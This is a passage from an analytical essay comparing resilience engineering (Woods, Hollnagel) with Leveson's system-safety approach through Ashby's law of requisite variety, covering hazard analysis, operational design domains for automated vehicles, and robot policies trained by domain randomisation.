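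This gives "improvisation" a fairly definite meaning. If a cooling pump fails, the operator moves up the hierarchy from the pump to its function, cooling, and then down to another source of water that no procedure mentions. In Ashby's terms, the response was always a column in the table, but nobody had matched it with the row for this fault. People can therefore extend the set of responses in use without new equipment, but only to responses the existing equipment permits. A computer could also check the water balance or search the hierarchy, so the method shows how a regulator might deal with an unlisted fault, but not that the regulator has to be a person.

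### What these writers take from Ashby

Vicente and Rasmussen cite the law of requisite variety, which they paraphrase as the principle that complex systems require complex controllers. They infer that the complexity of a process cannot be displaced, so the designer, the machine or the operator has to deal with it.

This treats complexity as a fixed quantity that people can pass around but never reduce. Ashby did not prove that. In his buffered version of the law, the surroundings can absorb variety without any response. If better insulation halved the heat loss of the house in the earlier example, the same heater and thermostat could keep it 40 degrees warmer than the outside air instead of 20, and nobody would have to respond to the cold in any new way. Vicente and Rasmussen could reply that the designer dealt with the complexity by adding insulation. That is a reasonable description, but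 then the principle no longer implies that any particular amount of complexity is left for operators.

They also cite the good regulator theorem, and infer that operators and machines together must embody the constraints of the process. The theorem requires much less, since even a lookup table satisfies it. Their better reason for displaying the constraints, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that broken constraints can reveal faults nobody listed.

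In their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel and the American engineer David Woods cite Ashby for the principle that a controller must have at least as much variety as a process to control it effectively. This strong form of the law leaves out buffering. Woods also cites Ashby's book and the good regulator paper in his later theory, described next, but he derives the theory from two assumptions of his own.

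Other writers borrow even less from Ashby. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, argues for adaptive capacity without mentioning him. Anthony Adamski and Ron Westrum take only the word "requisite" for their term "requisite imagination". Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to institutions and whole nations "more art than science".

Applying Ashby's theorem requires counting the disturbances and the available responses, and comparing them with the set of acceptable outcomes. Citing Ashby without a count makes the argument sound more authoritative but doesn't support it, so the case for relying on people has to rest on its other grounds.

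### Stretching near the boundary

Woods and Hollnagel helped found *resilience engineering*, a branch of safety research that studies how organisations cope with conditions they did not plan for. Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, traces the field to a 2004 meeting of researchers in Söderköping, Sweden. Hollnagel describes resilience in terms of the abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn.

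Patriarca distinguishes *complicated* systems, which people can in principle know through a set of rules, from *complex* ones, which nobody can describe completely. This definition makes it trivially true that designers cannot list everything that may happen in a complex system. Showing that a given plant or vehicle is complex in this sense still takes evidence. Even if it is, designers may be able to set a bound on what can happen without listing it all.

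Woods gives a more specific argument in his theory of *graceful extensibility*, which assumes that resources are always finite and that the world keeps changing. Because its resources are finite, a unit (a person, team, machine or organisation) can prepare to perform well in only a limited range of conditions, which Woods calls its envelope. Because the world changes, some events will fall near or beyond the edge of this range, and the edge itself will move. A *brittle* unit collapses suddenly at the edge. Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, an ability to stretch performance when an unexpected event reaches the edge.

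In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software engineering magazine Increment, Woods adds that no unit can have enough of this ability by itself. His example is an emergency room, which can adapt to a surge of patients up to a point. After a mass-casualty disaster, it needs staff, space and diagnostic services from the rest of the hospital. The other departments have to notice that it is running out of ways to cope and be willing to help. Woods calls this willingness *reciprocity*.

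Help also has to come in time, so Woods stresses anticipation. Suppose an emergency room can treat 12 patients an hour, and after a train crash 20 arrive every hour for three hours. Extra staff could treat another 8 an hour but need an hour to get there. If the emergency room calls them as the first patients arrive, the queue grows to 8 and then stops growing. If it waits until 16 people are in the queue, the extra staff arrive after three hours, when there are 24. Woods says studies of anaesthetists similarly found that the good ones noticed early signs that a bottleneck had become more likely and acted before they were sure.

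Woods's conclusion, as stated in a lecture abstract from the IEEE Control Systems Society, is that "viability requires extensibility". His two assumptions are hard to deny, but they do not fully support this conclusion. They imply that every unit has limits and that events may exceed them, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does. A bridge has finite strength and stands in a changing world, yet it may outlast its usefulness without ever meeting a load near its limit. The conclusion therefore also depends on the abstract's claim that all systems "regularly experience surprise" at their boundaries. This claim is empirical and would need separate evidence for each kind of system.

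The ability to stretch is also finite. If the emergency room and all its neighbours count as one large regulator, Ashby's law applies to that regulator just as it did to the emergency room alone. Extensibility lets a system handle more disturbances or fail less severely, but some disturbances will always exceed what it can handle. Extensibility also need not come from people, since a spare generator that starts when the first one overloads extends performance too.

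Woods separates two kinds of surprise that bear on what designers can know. One is an event that people had thought of but considered too improbable to prepare for. He gives the example of Hurricane Harvey, which by his account brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. If the label were accurate and the years independent, three such years in a row would have a probability of one in 125 million, so it is much more likely that the estimate was wrong. Houston's planners knew about floods. They had set the bound in the wrong place, which supports the claim that designers sometimes cannot set reliable bounds. (Woods warns against a related mistake. A flood that is rare in one town is common across a continent, because there are so many towns.)

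He calls the other kind *model surprise*, in which the event shows that people's understanding of the system no longer fits the world. He regards this kind as more important. It is also harder to prepare for, because a better estimate of frequency doesn't help if it is for the wrong sort of event. Woods says that when NASA's mission controllers rehearsed anomalies, they were practising teamwork more than particular repairs, because they did not expect the next anomaly to match any they had rehearsed.

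### Why tuning can make a system fragile

Woods also argues that improving a system for the disturbances people expect makes it more brittle when something else happens, which would matter even to designers with excellent information. He bases this on *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a 2000 paper by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle. They found that systems designed to perform well under particular uncertainties can be robust to those uncertainties but, in a phrase Woods quotes, "fragile to unexpected perturbations and design flaws". Engineers often call such systems "robust yet fragile".

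A simplified forest shows how this can happen. A strip of woodland is 12 kilometres long, and its owner can afford three firebreaks. A fire burns the whole block in which it starts and stops at the breaks. If the breaks are evenly spaced, each block is 3 kilometres long, so every fire destroys 3 kilometres of woodland.

Now suppose that 95 percent of fires start in the first 3 kilometres, near a road. The owner moves the breaks to kilometres 1, 2 and 3. A fire near the road then destroys 1 kilometre, while one anywhere else destroys the remaining 9. The average loss falls from 3 kilometres to 1.4. Years later the road closes, and fires become equally likely everywhere. Three quarters of them start in the 9-kilometre block, and the average loss rises to 7 kilometres, more than twice the 3 kilometres it would be with evenly spaced breaks.

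| Position of breaks (km) | Average loss, fires mostly near the road | Average loss, fires equally likely everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 | 3.0 km | 3.0 km |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 km | 7.0 km |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 | 1.1 km | 2.5 km |

In Ashby's terms, the owner found a constraint in the disturbances and used it. A regulator built around a constraint may do worse than a cruder one if the constraint disappears.

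The last row of the table shows that Woods's claim needs a qualification. An owner who can build five breaks can protect the woodland near the road without giving up protection elsewhere, and loses less in both situations. The fragility came from moving a fixed number of breaks away from the unlikely fires. Preparing for expected disturbances makes a system more fragile when it takes resources from something else, or when people use the improvement as a reason to remove a safety margin. Woods thinks organisations under pressure to work "faster, better, and cheaper" usually do one or the other. That is a plausible claim about organisations, but Carlson and Doyle's mathematics cannot establish it.

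Woods also holds that as systems grow larger and more interdependent, their average performance improves while the proportion of large failures goes up. He mentions computer failures in June 2018 that stopped online financial trading at the British bank TSB and at Canadian stock exchanges. These examples show that large failures happen in systems that had been improving, but he would need counts of large and small failures over time to show that the proportion of large ones is growing.

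According to Woods, systems made brittle by optimisation fail less often than one would expect because people catch most of the trouble first. He calls this "SNAFU catching", after the American soldiers' acronym for a situation that is normally in a mess. Organisations succeed, he writes, because responsible people make the system work "despite its design". They do it so smoothly that managers fail to see how difficult it is, which he calls the fluency law.

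This may well be true of hospitals and of the large web services that Woods and his colleagues have studied, where outages and near-outages are common even at the best companies. It is difficult to test as a general explanation. A plant with few failures might have excellent operators, generous safety margins, or few unusual events to deal with. To tell these apart, somebody has to record how often people intervened and what would have happened if they had not. Woods recommends something close to this. He wants organisations to study incidents that people handled well, in addition to those that did damage.

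### What guided adaptability asks of an organisation

Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, use these ideas to advise people who manage safety, and describe two approaches. Under *centralised control*, managers decide in advance what is safe, write it into procedures and attribute accidents to departures from the plan. Under *guided adaptability*, managers assume that no plan will ever fit the work completely and help front-line staff depart from it safely. Provan and colleagues want the second approach to build on the first, and do not propose abolishing procedures.

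The organisation has to look for ways it might fail and watch for signs that its safety margins are shrinking. It has to keep spare people and equipment that it can redeploy, even though efficiency drives tend to remove them. It also has to give up production for safety sometimes. Workers need to be free to make decisions on the spot without fear of punishment, and information has to move freely between departments, contractors, manufacturers and regulators. Safety staff should spend time watching ordinary work to learn how it differs from what managers imagine.

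Some of these demands conflict. Woods writes that pressure to follow the rules discourages the initiative people need when the rules stop working. But he also warns that without direction, people who use their initiative may work at cross-purposes. An organisation therefore has to decide how much freedom to give each team and adjust it as the risk of surprise changes. It cannot work out the right amount from Ashby's law or Woods's two assumptions.

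Provan and colleagues justify the approach by asserting that "people, and only people" can adapt to a complex and changing world and bridge the gaps in technology and procedures. This is the strongest form of the premise about people. They base their advice on it, but it does not follow from the incompleteness of plans. They also report no compelling evidence that safety professionals, most of whom practise centralised control, improve the safety of their organisations. This is a good reason to question present practice, but it doesn't show that the alternative works better. They name Nancy Leveson among the writers who called for more attention to adaptability, although her remedy is to limit conditions and design control into the system.

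An organisation's adaptive capacity is also hard to measure before it is needed. Patriarca describes one widely used method, the resilience analysis grid. Analysts define the system, adapt a standard set of questions to it, and ask people who work there to rate its ability to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. They combine the ratings in a star-shaped chart. The survey can show that staff think their organisation is bad at learning, for example, but they may be wrong about how it would perform in an event that none of them has experienced.

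While Provan and colleagues mainly prepare people to handle what designers miss, Adamski and Westrum try to help designers anticipate more. In a 2003 handbook chapter, they introduced *requisite imagination*, the skill of foreseeing what might go wrong with a design. A designer with this skill considers not only the intended use but also the conditions in which people will really work and how similar designs have failed.

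If designers can improve at this, then some of the conditions missing from their lists could have been listed. That weakens but doesn't refute the claim that designers cannot anticipate what matters, because better imagination may still leave dangerous gaps. The word "requisite" also doesn't fit here as it does in Ashby's law. Ashby can state the least variety a regulator needs for a given table, but nobody can state the least imagination a designer needs, because that depends on the rows nobody has thought of, which a designer cannot count.

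### Doctors and ventilators in early 2020

Woods's example of people adapting when existing rules no longer fit comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. He says in the interview that pre-pandemic guidelines advised doctors to respond aggressively to low blood oxygen. With the new disease, doctors did not know whether to put patients on ventilators quickly or wait, and they had to learn that the aggressive response could be excessive. An informal network of physicians quickly formed, without planning, to work out the best treatment. Woods sees this as a classic case of extensibility because the doctors were ready to revise what they normally did.

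The example supports the claim that designers cannot list every condition. The guidelines were written before the disease existed, so they could not include evidence about it, and their writers could not have known that the advice might be wrong for it. A general bound on blood oxygen did not solve the problem either, because the same low reading now seemed to require a different response.

This case gives less support to the claim that conditions exceed the available responses. Doctors could already ventilate a patient early or wait, but they did not know which patients needed which treatment. In terms of the entropy version of Ashby's law, the set of responses was large enough, but the responses did not carry enough information about the disturbance. The physicians' network improved the match between responses and disturbances, and as far as Woods's account shows, it did not have to invent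 a treatment.

In this example, limiting conditions could not have removed the surplus, because hospitals could not restrict themselves to familiar diseases. Governments restricted people's activities to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, which could reduce the number of patients but could not make the disease familiar.

The evidence that people can handle the surplus is mixed. The doctors did revise a standard practice without waiting for a new rule, but Woods gives no figures for patient outcomes, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also had time to compare cases with colleagues elsewhere, which a driver about to crash does not have. In the same interview, Woods describes people also facing a new disease who adapted badly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, sent hospitals revised guidance several times a day, and the hospitals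 struggled to keep up. Woods attributes the difference to organisation, since emergency rooms are set up to change quickly and the agencies and hospital systems around them were not.

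## The view that conditions should be limited and control designed in

People who respond well to an emergency usually rely on supplies, radios and training arranged beforehand. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer with decades of experience in safety engineering, concludes from this in *Safety III* (2020) that people can adapt only as far as the design of their system allows. Her paper is a long attack on "Safety-II", Hollnagel's name for managing safety by studying how work usually goes right and treating people's ability to adjust as a resource.

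She and other system-safety engineers dispute the premise that nobody can remove the surplus of conditions at an acceptable cost. Engineers can keep a system out of some conditions, for example by not sending a driverless car out in snow. They can also enforce a limit on what the system does, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, regardless of what threatens to breach it. Both approaches are consistent with Ashby's law. Avoiding snow reduces the number of disturbances, and enforcing the distance lets one response handle many of them.

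### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. A *hazard* is a system state that will lead to such a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the position of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. They first try to eliminate it from the design. If they can't, they make it less likely, then try to stop it from causing a loss, and as a last resort limit the damage.

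Working with hazards keeps the list short. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, recommend no more than about seven to ten for a whole system. Engineers restate each hazard as a *safety constraint*, so "aircraft come too close" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum separation". Unlike a constraint in Ashby's sense, this is a rule that engineers have to enforce. The rule stays the same across the countless ways that storms, crowded schedules and pilots' mistakes can threaten the separation.

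Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) attributes accidents to inadequate control of hazards, whereas older theories describe a chain of failures. In STAMP, a controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback, and keeps a *process model*, its record of the process's state. The same loop can describe software running an engine, a crew supervising the software, or a government agency supervising an airline. The idea is close to Ashby's, and the handbook recommends his 1956 book "perhaps for historical interest".

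Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded, so its software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas stress that no component had failed. Conditions had not exceeded the controller's responses either, since the lander only had to keep its engines running.

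### The record of relying on operators

Leveson calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She says it revives practices that engineers abandoned long ago and that survive in industries that have many accidents and blame them on operators. One of her reasons is that operators can't judge a practice by its results, because a shortcut may do no harm for years, until the other conditions for an accident are present. Another is that operators need working equipment. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the basement that housed the electrical supply, so the operators could not take actions they might otherwise have taken.

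Leveson's most impressive evidence for designed control comes from American submarines. Before 1963, the United States lost a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. After losing the USS Thresher that year, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program devoted to a single hazard, the inability to control flooding and recover from it. Over the next 57 years the Navy lost no submarine in the program, whereas the old rate would have meant 19 to 28 losses. Submarines also changed in other ways over that time, so the whole difference can't be attributed to SUBSAFE. The program also depends heavily on audits, training and safety culture. Leveson counts all of these as control, but they make SUBSAFE weaker evidence for relying on equipment rather than people.

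The evidence against relying on operators is thinner. She writes that workplace safety and healthcare, which have had the least success in reducing accidents, concentrated on workers' behaviour, while commercial aviation engineered the whole system. She gives no accident rates that allow for differences between these fields, such as hospital patients already being ill when they arrive. Managers who concentrate on workers' behaviour have often just demanded that workers follow the rules, which Hollnagel and Woods also oppose, so the record in workplace safety and healthcare is stronger evidence against blaming operators than against helping them adapt.

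Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) argue in *Variability* that managers who trust their staff to cope can save the cost of analysing what might go wrong, and of the protection such an analysis would call for. Some events that the analysis would have found then come as surprises. This is plausible, although they don't measure how often it happens. They also warn that a system may be called "resilient" only because its boundary leaves out the people it harms. For example, Faro airport in Portugal looks resilient if the passengers are left out, because it reopened within 24 hours of a crash that killed more than 50 people.

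### Finding unsafe commands without listing their causes

Leveson's method for analysing a design is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The handbook demonstrates it on an aircraft's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes after landing.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. One hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing.
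2. They draw the control loops. The crew arms the autobrake, the autobrake commands the brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels.
3. They take each command and work out when it would be unsafe, using the four types in the table below. They then turn each unsafe command into a rule, such as "the autobrake must brake after landing when it is armed".
4. They work backwards from each unsafe command to what might cause it, and also look for ways in which the equipment might fail to carry out a correct command.

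| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the autobrake |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking after landing |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | Braking during a normal take-off |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

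An autobrake might not brake after landing because its process model still shows the aircraft in the air. This could happen if the touchdown signal never arrives because the wheels are skimming over water on the runway, a crosswind landing has produced conflicting readings, or a sensor has failed.

Before anybody thought of a wet runway, the analysts already had the rule that the autobrake must brake. A separate way for the pilots to brake by hand will help with all the causes on the list and many that aren't on it. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a tutorial by the handbook's other author, organises the last step further by sorting scenarios into four classes according to which parts of the loop are unsafe and which are still good. Analysts then look for solutions in each class.

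Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe command as "provably complete". This is a reasonable claim about commands, since a controller either gives one or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But the claim does not extend to the situations in which a command is unsafe, and analysts still have to think of those.

An incident on the Washington state ferries shows the difference. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars, and they were stuck on board until tow trucks came. "The device disables the car when it should not" belongs to the second type, but writing that down doesn't bring ferries to mind. An analyst would still have to ask when a car might move with its engine off without being stolen. That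 question is far narrower than asking what could go wrong with a rental car, and a good analyst might well answer it. STPA reduces how much designers have to imagine, but they still have to imagine some conditions themselves.

The handbook reports many comparisons with older methods, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure through combinations of earlier ones. In all of them, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more. Some of the systems had already had an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA found the cause. This is encouraging, but the report comes from the people who developed the method. Comparing methods also can't reveal the scenarios that all of them missed.

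### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles limit conditions by stating an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The usual definition comes from J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International. As quoted in ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, it says the domain can restrict environment, geography and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. A developer might allow a shuttle to drive only by day, below 50 km/h, on mapped streets without snow.

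SAE International's *J3016* (2018), a recommended practice that defines terms, bases its levels of automation on who has the role of driving and who has to take over when something goes wrong. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system handles the takeover itself, and at Level 5 its domain has no limits. A role is what the design expects of somebody, whatever that person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The levels therefore specify who is supposed to deal with an exit from the domain, but they are not evidence that that person or system will manage it.

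ISO 34503, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets requirements for classifying operating conditions in a hierarchy and for the format of a domain's written definition (ISO, 2023). The classification covers static features, such as junctions and signs, and changing ones, such as weather, lighting and other traffic. It has separate headings for the type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface of the part of the road a vehicle can drive on. AVSC, an industry group, offers its own list of variables for fleets of Level 4 vehicles.

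These documents standardise how a domain is described, so a developer can follow the format perfectly and still choose a domain too wide for the vehicle. Some attributes are also hard to define. Rain varies continuously from drizzle to downpour, so somebody has to decide where "heavy" rain begins and how the vehicle will measure it.

The vehicle then has to detect when it is leaving the domain. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an introduction from the German research organisation, says that the vehicle must continuously compare actual conditions with the specification. If it detects an exit, it carries out a response chosen in advance, such as driving to a nearby roadside parking area and waiting for instructions. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain*, an online guide, adds that the vehicle needs more than its position on a map, and can also use weather data, the quality of lane markings,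 the certainty of its location estimate, and the health of its sensors. It needs margins so that it can act before conditions become unsafe.

According to *Level of Driving Automation*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, a Level 3 system must determine whether it is about to exceed its limits and ask the person to intervene in good time. The warning time depends on the limit. A car with a good map can announce the end of a motorway minutes ahead, but if it is travelling at 100 km/h and its sensors first detect a fog bank at 150 metres, it has about five seconds.

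At Level 4 the vehicle has to reach a *minimal risk condition* without a driver, which often means stopping somewhere safe. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls this term in J3016 ambiguous. In Ashby's framework, the developer has enlarged the set of acceptable outcomes to include stopping safely before the destination. Stopping can then cover many conditions, but not all of them. It is a poor response on a level crossing, for instance.

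### What exclusion gains and costs

Suppose a shuttle service distinguishes five kinds of weather (dry, rain, fog, snow and ice), four kinds of light (day, twilight, night on lit streets and night on unlit streets), ten road layouts and five levels of traffic. Together these make 1,000 conditions. The shuttle has 12 responses, each of which handles at most 50 conditions. It can therefore cover at most 600, which leaves a residual variety of at least 400.

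Each kind of weather accounts for 200 conditions. If the operator suspends the service in snow and ice, 600 conditions remain, and the shuttle is just within its covering limit. Full coverage is then possible but not guaranteed, because the responses may overlap. If all 12 share the same ten easy conditions, they cover no more than 490. The operator then has to exclude fog as well, and still has to check that the responses cover the remaining 400 conditions.

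Suppose people request 10,000 trips a year, 8 percent of them in snow or ice, 4 percent in fog and 30 percent at night.

| Excluded conditions | Conditions left | Trips lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Snow and ice | 600 | 800 |
| Snow, ice and fog | 400 | 1,200 |
| Night, on lit and unlit streets | 500 | 3,000 |

Excluding snow and ice removes 40 percent of the conditions but only 8 percent of the trips. Excluding night removes fewer conditions than excluding snow, ice and fog does, but more than twice as many trips.

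Counting trips leaves out what happens to the people who wanted them. If they drive themselves over the ice instead, the operator has moved some of the risk outside the system without removing it. Ale and colleagues accuse Safety-II of shifting risk in this way, but excluding conditions can do it too. How much is lost by limiting operation also depends on the service. A sightseeing shuttle can stop running when it snows, but an ambulance service can't. The premise that limits sacrifice too much may therefore be false for one vehicle and true for another on the same road.

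### Unnoticed exits and a changing world

Resilience engineers reply that a system can cross its limits without anybody noticing. The part of a vehicle that detects exits is itself a regulator, and can react only to what it can measure and what somebody put in the specification. In the example, 9,200 trips remain after the operator excludes snow and ice. If snow begins to fall during 1 percent of them, the shuttle has to detect 92 exits a year. If it misses one in twenty, about five trips a year continue in snow that it was never designed for. If nobody thought to list wet leaves, it will not report them at all. (How often real driverless cars leave their domains has to come from their operating records.)

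They also reply that the world changes after designers have written the specification. In the version of this argument that Leveson quotes, Hollnagel calls a system "intractable" if, among other things, it changes before anybody can finish describing it. He says that where technology and people work together, nobody can specify the environment completely and it doesn't stay constant, so people have to act as a buffer between the system and its surroundings.

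Leveson answers that she has never met an engineer who thought it possible to foresee everything, and that engineers themselves talk about "unknown unknowns". She also argues that cars and aircraft are not intractable, since engineers could not build them without understanding how they work. If the designers of a dangerous system don't understand it, she argues, an operator has little chance of working it out during an emergency. This is a good reason not to leave operators in charge of a machine nobody understands, but it doesn't answer Hollnagel's point about the environment. Engineers can know exactly how a car works without knowing what will be on the road in ten years.

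She gives a better answer in the handbook, where she says designers should write down the assumptions on which safety depends and decide who will check each one, when, and what to do if it no longer holds. They can help keep an assumption true with measures such as an interlock, or prepare for its failure with measures such as an automatic shutdown. They also name *signposts*, future events that should trigger a new check. For TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision, a signpost might be heavier traffic or a reduction in the required separation.

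Both sides could cite the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Safety depended on having two air traffic controllers on duty, on pilots obeying TCAS if it contradicted the ground controller, and on airlines training them to do so. Leveson and Thomas report that the control centre had been working at night without the second controller for some time, and that the airline involved had long failed to give the training. Apparently either nobody was responsible for checking the training or whoever was responsible had not done it. So even in a closely regulated industry, limits had been crossed for a long time without anyone acting. But Leveson's answer seems right to me for assumptions like these, which were known and could have been checked by looking at a duty roster and a training record.

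The checks cover only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and probably nobody at the rental company wrote down that a car moving with its engine off is being stolen. As a partial remedy, the handbook recommends that when a hazard engineers thought they had eliminated occurs anyway, they repair the fault and also look for the gap in their process that let it through. This works for causes that nobody listed, but only after the hazard has occurred, and the first occurrence may be an accident.

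### Where the two camps agree

Surfing Complexity, a software engineer's blog, argues that the milder forms of the two positions are complementary, because depending on human adaptation is both dangerous and inevitable. It traces the remaining dispute to Leveson's statement that for engineered systems "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior". One reader objected that emergent behaviour is by definition unknown before testing. This disagreement is partly about the word "emergent", which Leveson applies to any property that arises from the way parts interact, whether or not anybody predicted it. The rest is a factual question about how many dangerous interactions analysts find before a system goes into use, and neither side offers a figure.

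The two sides' practical advice overlaps a good deal. Leveson writes that engineers leave people in systems because they need them to deal with unexpected events. To succeed, she says, people must find out about a hazardous state in time, have accurate information about the system, and have some action available that will get it out of danger. She gives the example of an autopilot that compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could, which left the pilots too little time to diagnose the problem. Vicente and Rasmussen's displays serve the same purpose, and Leveson credits Rasmussen with a similar principle, that operators should be able to see and reverse their errors. The advocates of guided adaptability, for their part, keep procedures and build on central control.

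The camps differ more over a system that stays safe only because its operators keep improvising. Woods would protect the spare resources and freedom that let them improvise. Leveson would treat the improvisation as a sign that the designers have left a hazard uncontrolled, and would change the design. She accepts that redesign has limits too, because designers may be unable to provide for some unforeseen events. Since neither people nor automation can prevent every loss, she wants decision-makers to consider these limits when they decide whether to build an extremely dangerous system and how much autonomy to give it.

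## The view that broadly trained systems can meet conditions nobody listed

Woods and Leveson mostly write about machines whose designers decided how the machine should respond to each kind of event. For many newer robots, engineers instead set up a training process that produces a *policy*, a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands, without anyone specifying what the robot should do in a particular condition such as wet grass.

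Two premises of the design argument are that conditions outnumber the controller's responses, and that designers can neither list those conditions nor set bounds that would serve in place of a list. Broad training could undermine both. If it produces suitable responses to conditions that no designer considered, the controller may handle conditions missing from the designers' list.

### What training does to Ashby's table

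The designers of a rule-based controller choose the column for each row of Ashby's table themselves. For a row they never thought of, the controller produces whatever response its rules happen to give. Training makes these choices automatically for every input the sensors can deliver.

The case for learning depends on the system's responses being good ones, since even a thermostat responds to every input, including wrong readings from a thermometer that has slipped out of the bath. The reason to expect good responses is constraint, Ashby's term for regularities that make the real variety smaller than it looks. Wet grass, spilled oil and loose gravel, for example, can all make a foot slip. Training that captures this regularity can produce one way of walking for all of them, and for other slippery surfaces that nobody listed.

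Modern robots also have too many possible responses for anyone to assign manually. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that OpenAI trained to control a mechanical hand. The policy chooses among 11 settings for each of 20 joints, 12.5 times a second. It therefore has about 6.7 × 10²⁰ possible commands at each step, or 69 bits, and can send about 865 bits a second, compared with about 6.3 for the ship's bridge in Ashby's exercise. A hand like this seldom lacks variety. The hard part is matching commands to conditions, which training improves.

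Training does not add to the responses a system's hardware can make. It cannot make a motor stronger or a gripper longer, so the system still cannot handle a condition for which its hardware has no adequate response.

### Varying the simulation until reality looks ordinary

A robot can practise faster in simulation than on real hardware, and its mistakes break nothing. But every simulation is slightly wrong, and a policy that relies on its errors fails on the real machine. *Domain randomisation* varies the simulation randomly during training so that the policy is less likely to rely on any particular error.

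1. Engineers choose the quantities in the simulation that may differ from reality, such as friction, the size of an object, or the delay before a motor responds.
2. For each practice run, the computer draws new values for these quantities at random.
3. The policy improves by trial and error, with rewards for success and penalties for failure. It never receives the values themselves. A policy that works at only one level of friction scores badly, so training favours policies that work across the range.
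4. Engineers load the finished policy onto the real robot. If the range was wide enough, reality is one more draw.

OpenAI's engineers automated the choice of how wide each range should be. Their program began with a single simulation, matched to measurements of the real hand. It then set one quantity at a time to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, against 9.8 on Earth, and the mass of the cube from 36 to 158 grams. A policy that tolerates such unrealistic gravity can probably also tolerate smaller errors that nobody identified. The engineers also used randomly generated networks to disturb the simulation, as a stand-in for physical effects they had not modelled.

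They compared methods on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to a new orientation up to 50 times in a row without dropping it. They ran each policy 500 times in simulation and ten times on the real hand.

| Policy | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by engineers | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
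| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With equal training time, the automatic ranges produced about five times as many successes on the real hand as the engineers' ranges, although they did slightly worse in simulation. The policy with the longest training also used more computing power, so breadth may not explain all of its lead. A policy trained on the engineers' ranges had averaged 18.8 successes in earlier work, but averaged only 4.0 after changes to the equipment. Resilience engineers worry about this sort of change, which comes after the design is finished. The automatic method worked better after the change because it did not depend on somebody retuning the ranges.

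Randomisation mattered even more for the camera system, a separate network that estimates the cube's orientation. When trained on unvaried images, it was wrong by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real pictures. Training on varied images raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real pictures to 7.8 degrees.

The Rubik's cube was a harder test, because its faces jam if they are slightly out of line. An existing program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them. Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 successful moves. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves. It got at least halfway to a solution in six trials out of ten and solved the cube in two. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

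The engineers then tried disturbances that were absent from training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns in every case. Akkaya and colleagues did not count successes in these tests, so the results show that the policy did not fail immediately, but not how much each disturbance worsened its performance. Even without a glove, the hand was far from reliable, finishing only two scrambles in ten.

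### Finding out about the ground while walking on it

A drawback of randomisation is that a policy that has to walk on ice and on carpet, and cannot tell which it is on, will walk cautiously on both. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, avoided this compromise with "rapid motor adaptation", which they tested on a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. The robot had no cameras and sensed only its joints, its tilt, and whether each foot was touching the ground.

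They trained it in two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the policy practised with full information about its surroundings, given as 17 numbers for friction, the load on the robot's back, the strength of each motor and so on. A network compressed these into eight numbers before passing them to the policy. Because the network and the policy trained together, the eight numbers came to represent what mattered for choosing a movement.

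A real robot does not have the 17 numbers, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate the eight from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. For example, if the robot pushes with a leg and the foot travels further than it should, the ground is probably slippery. On the real robot, this estimate changes ten times a second, while the policy, which stays the same throughout, issues commands a hundred times a second.

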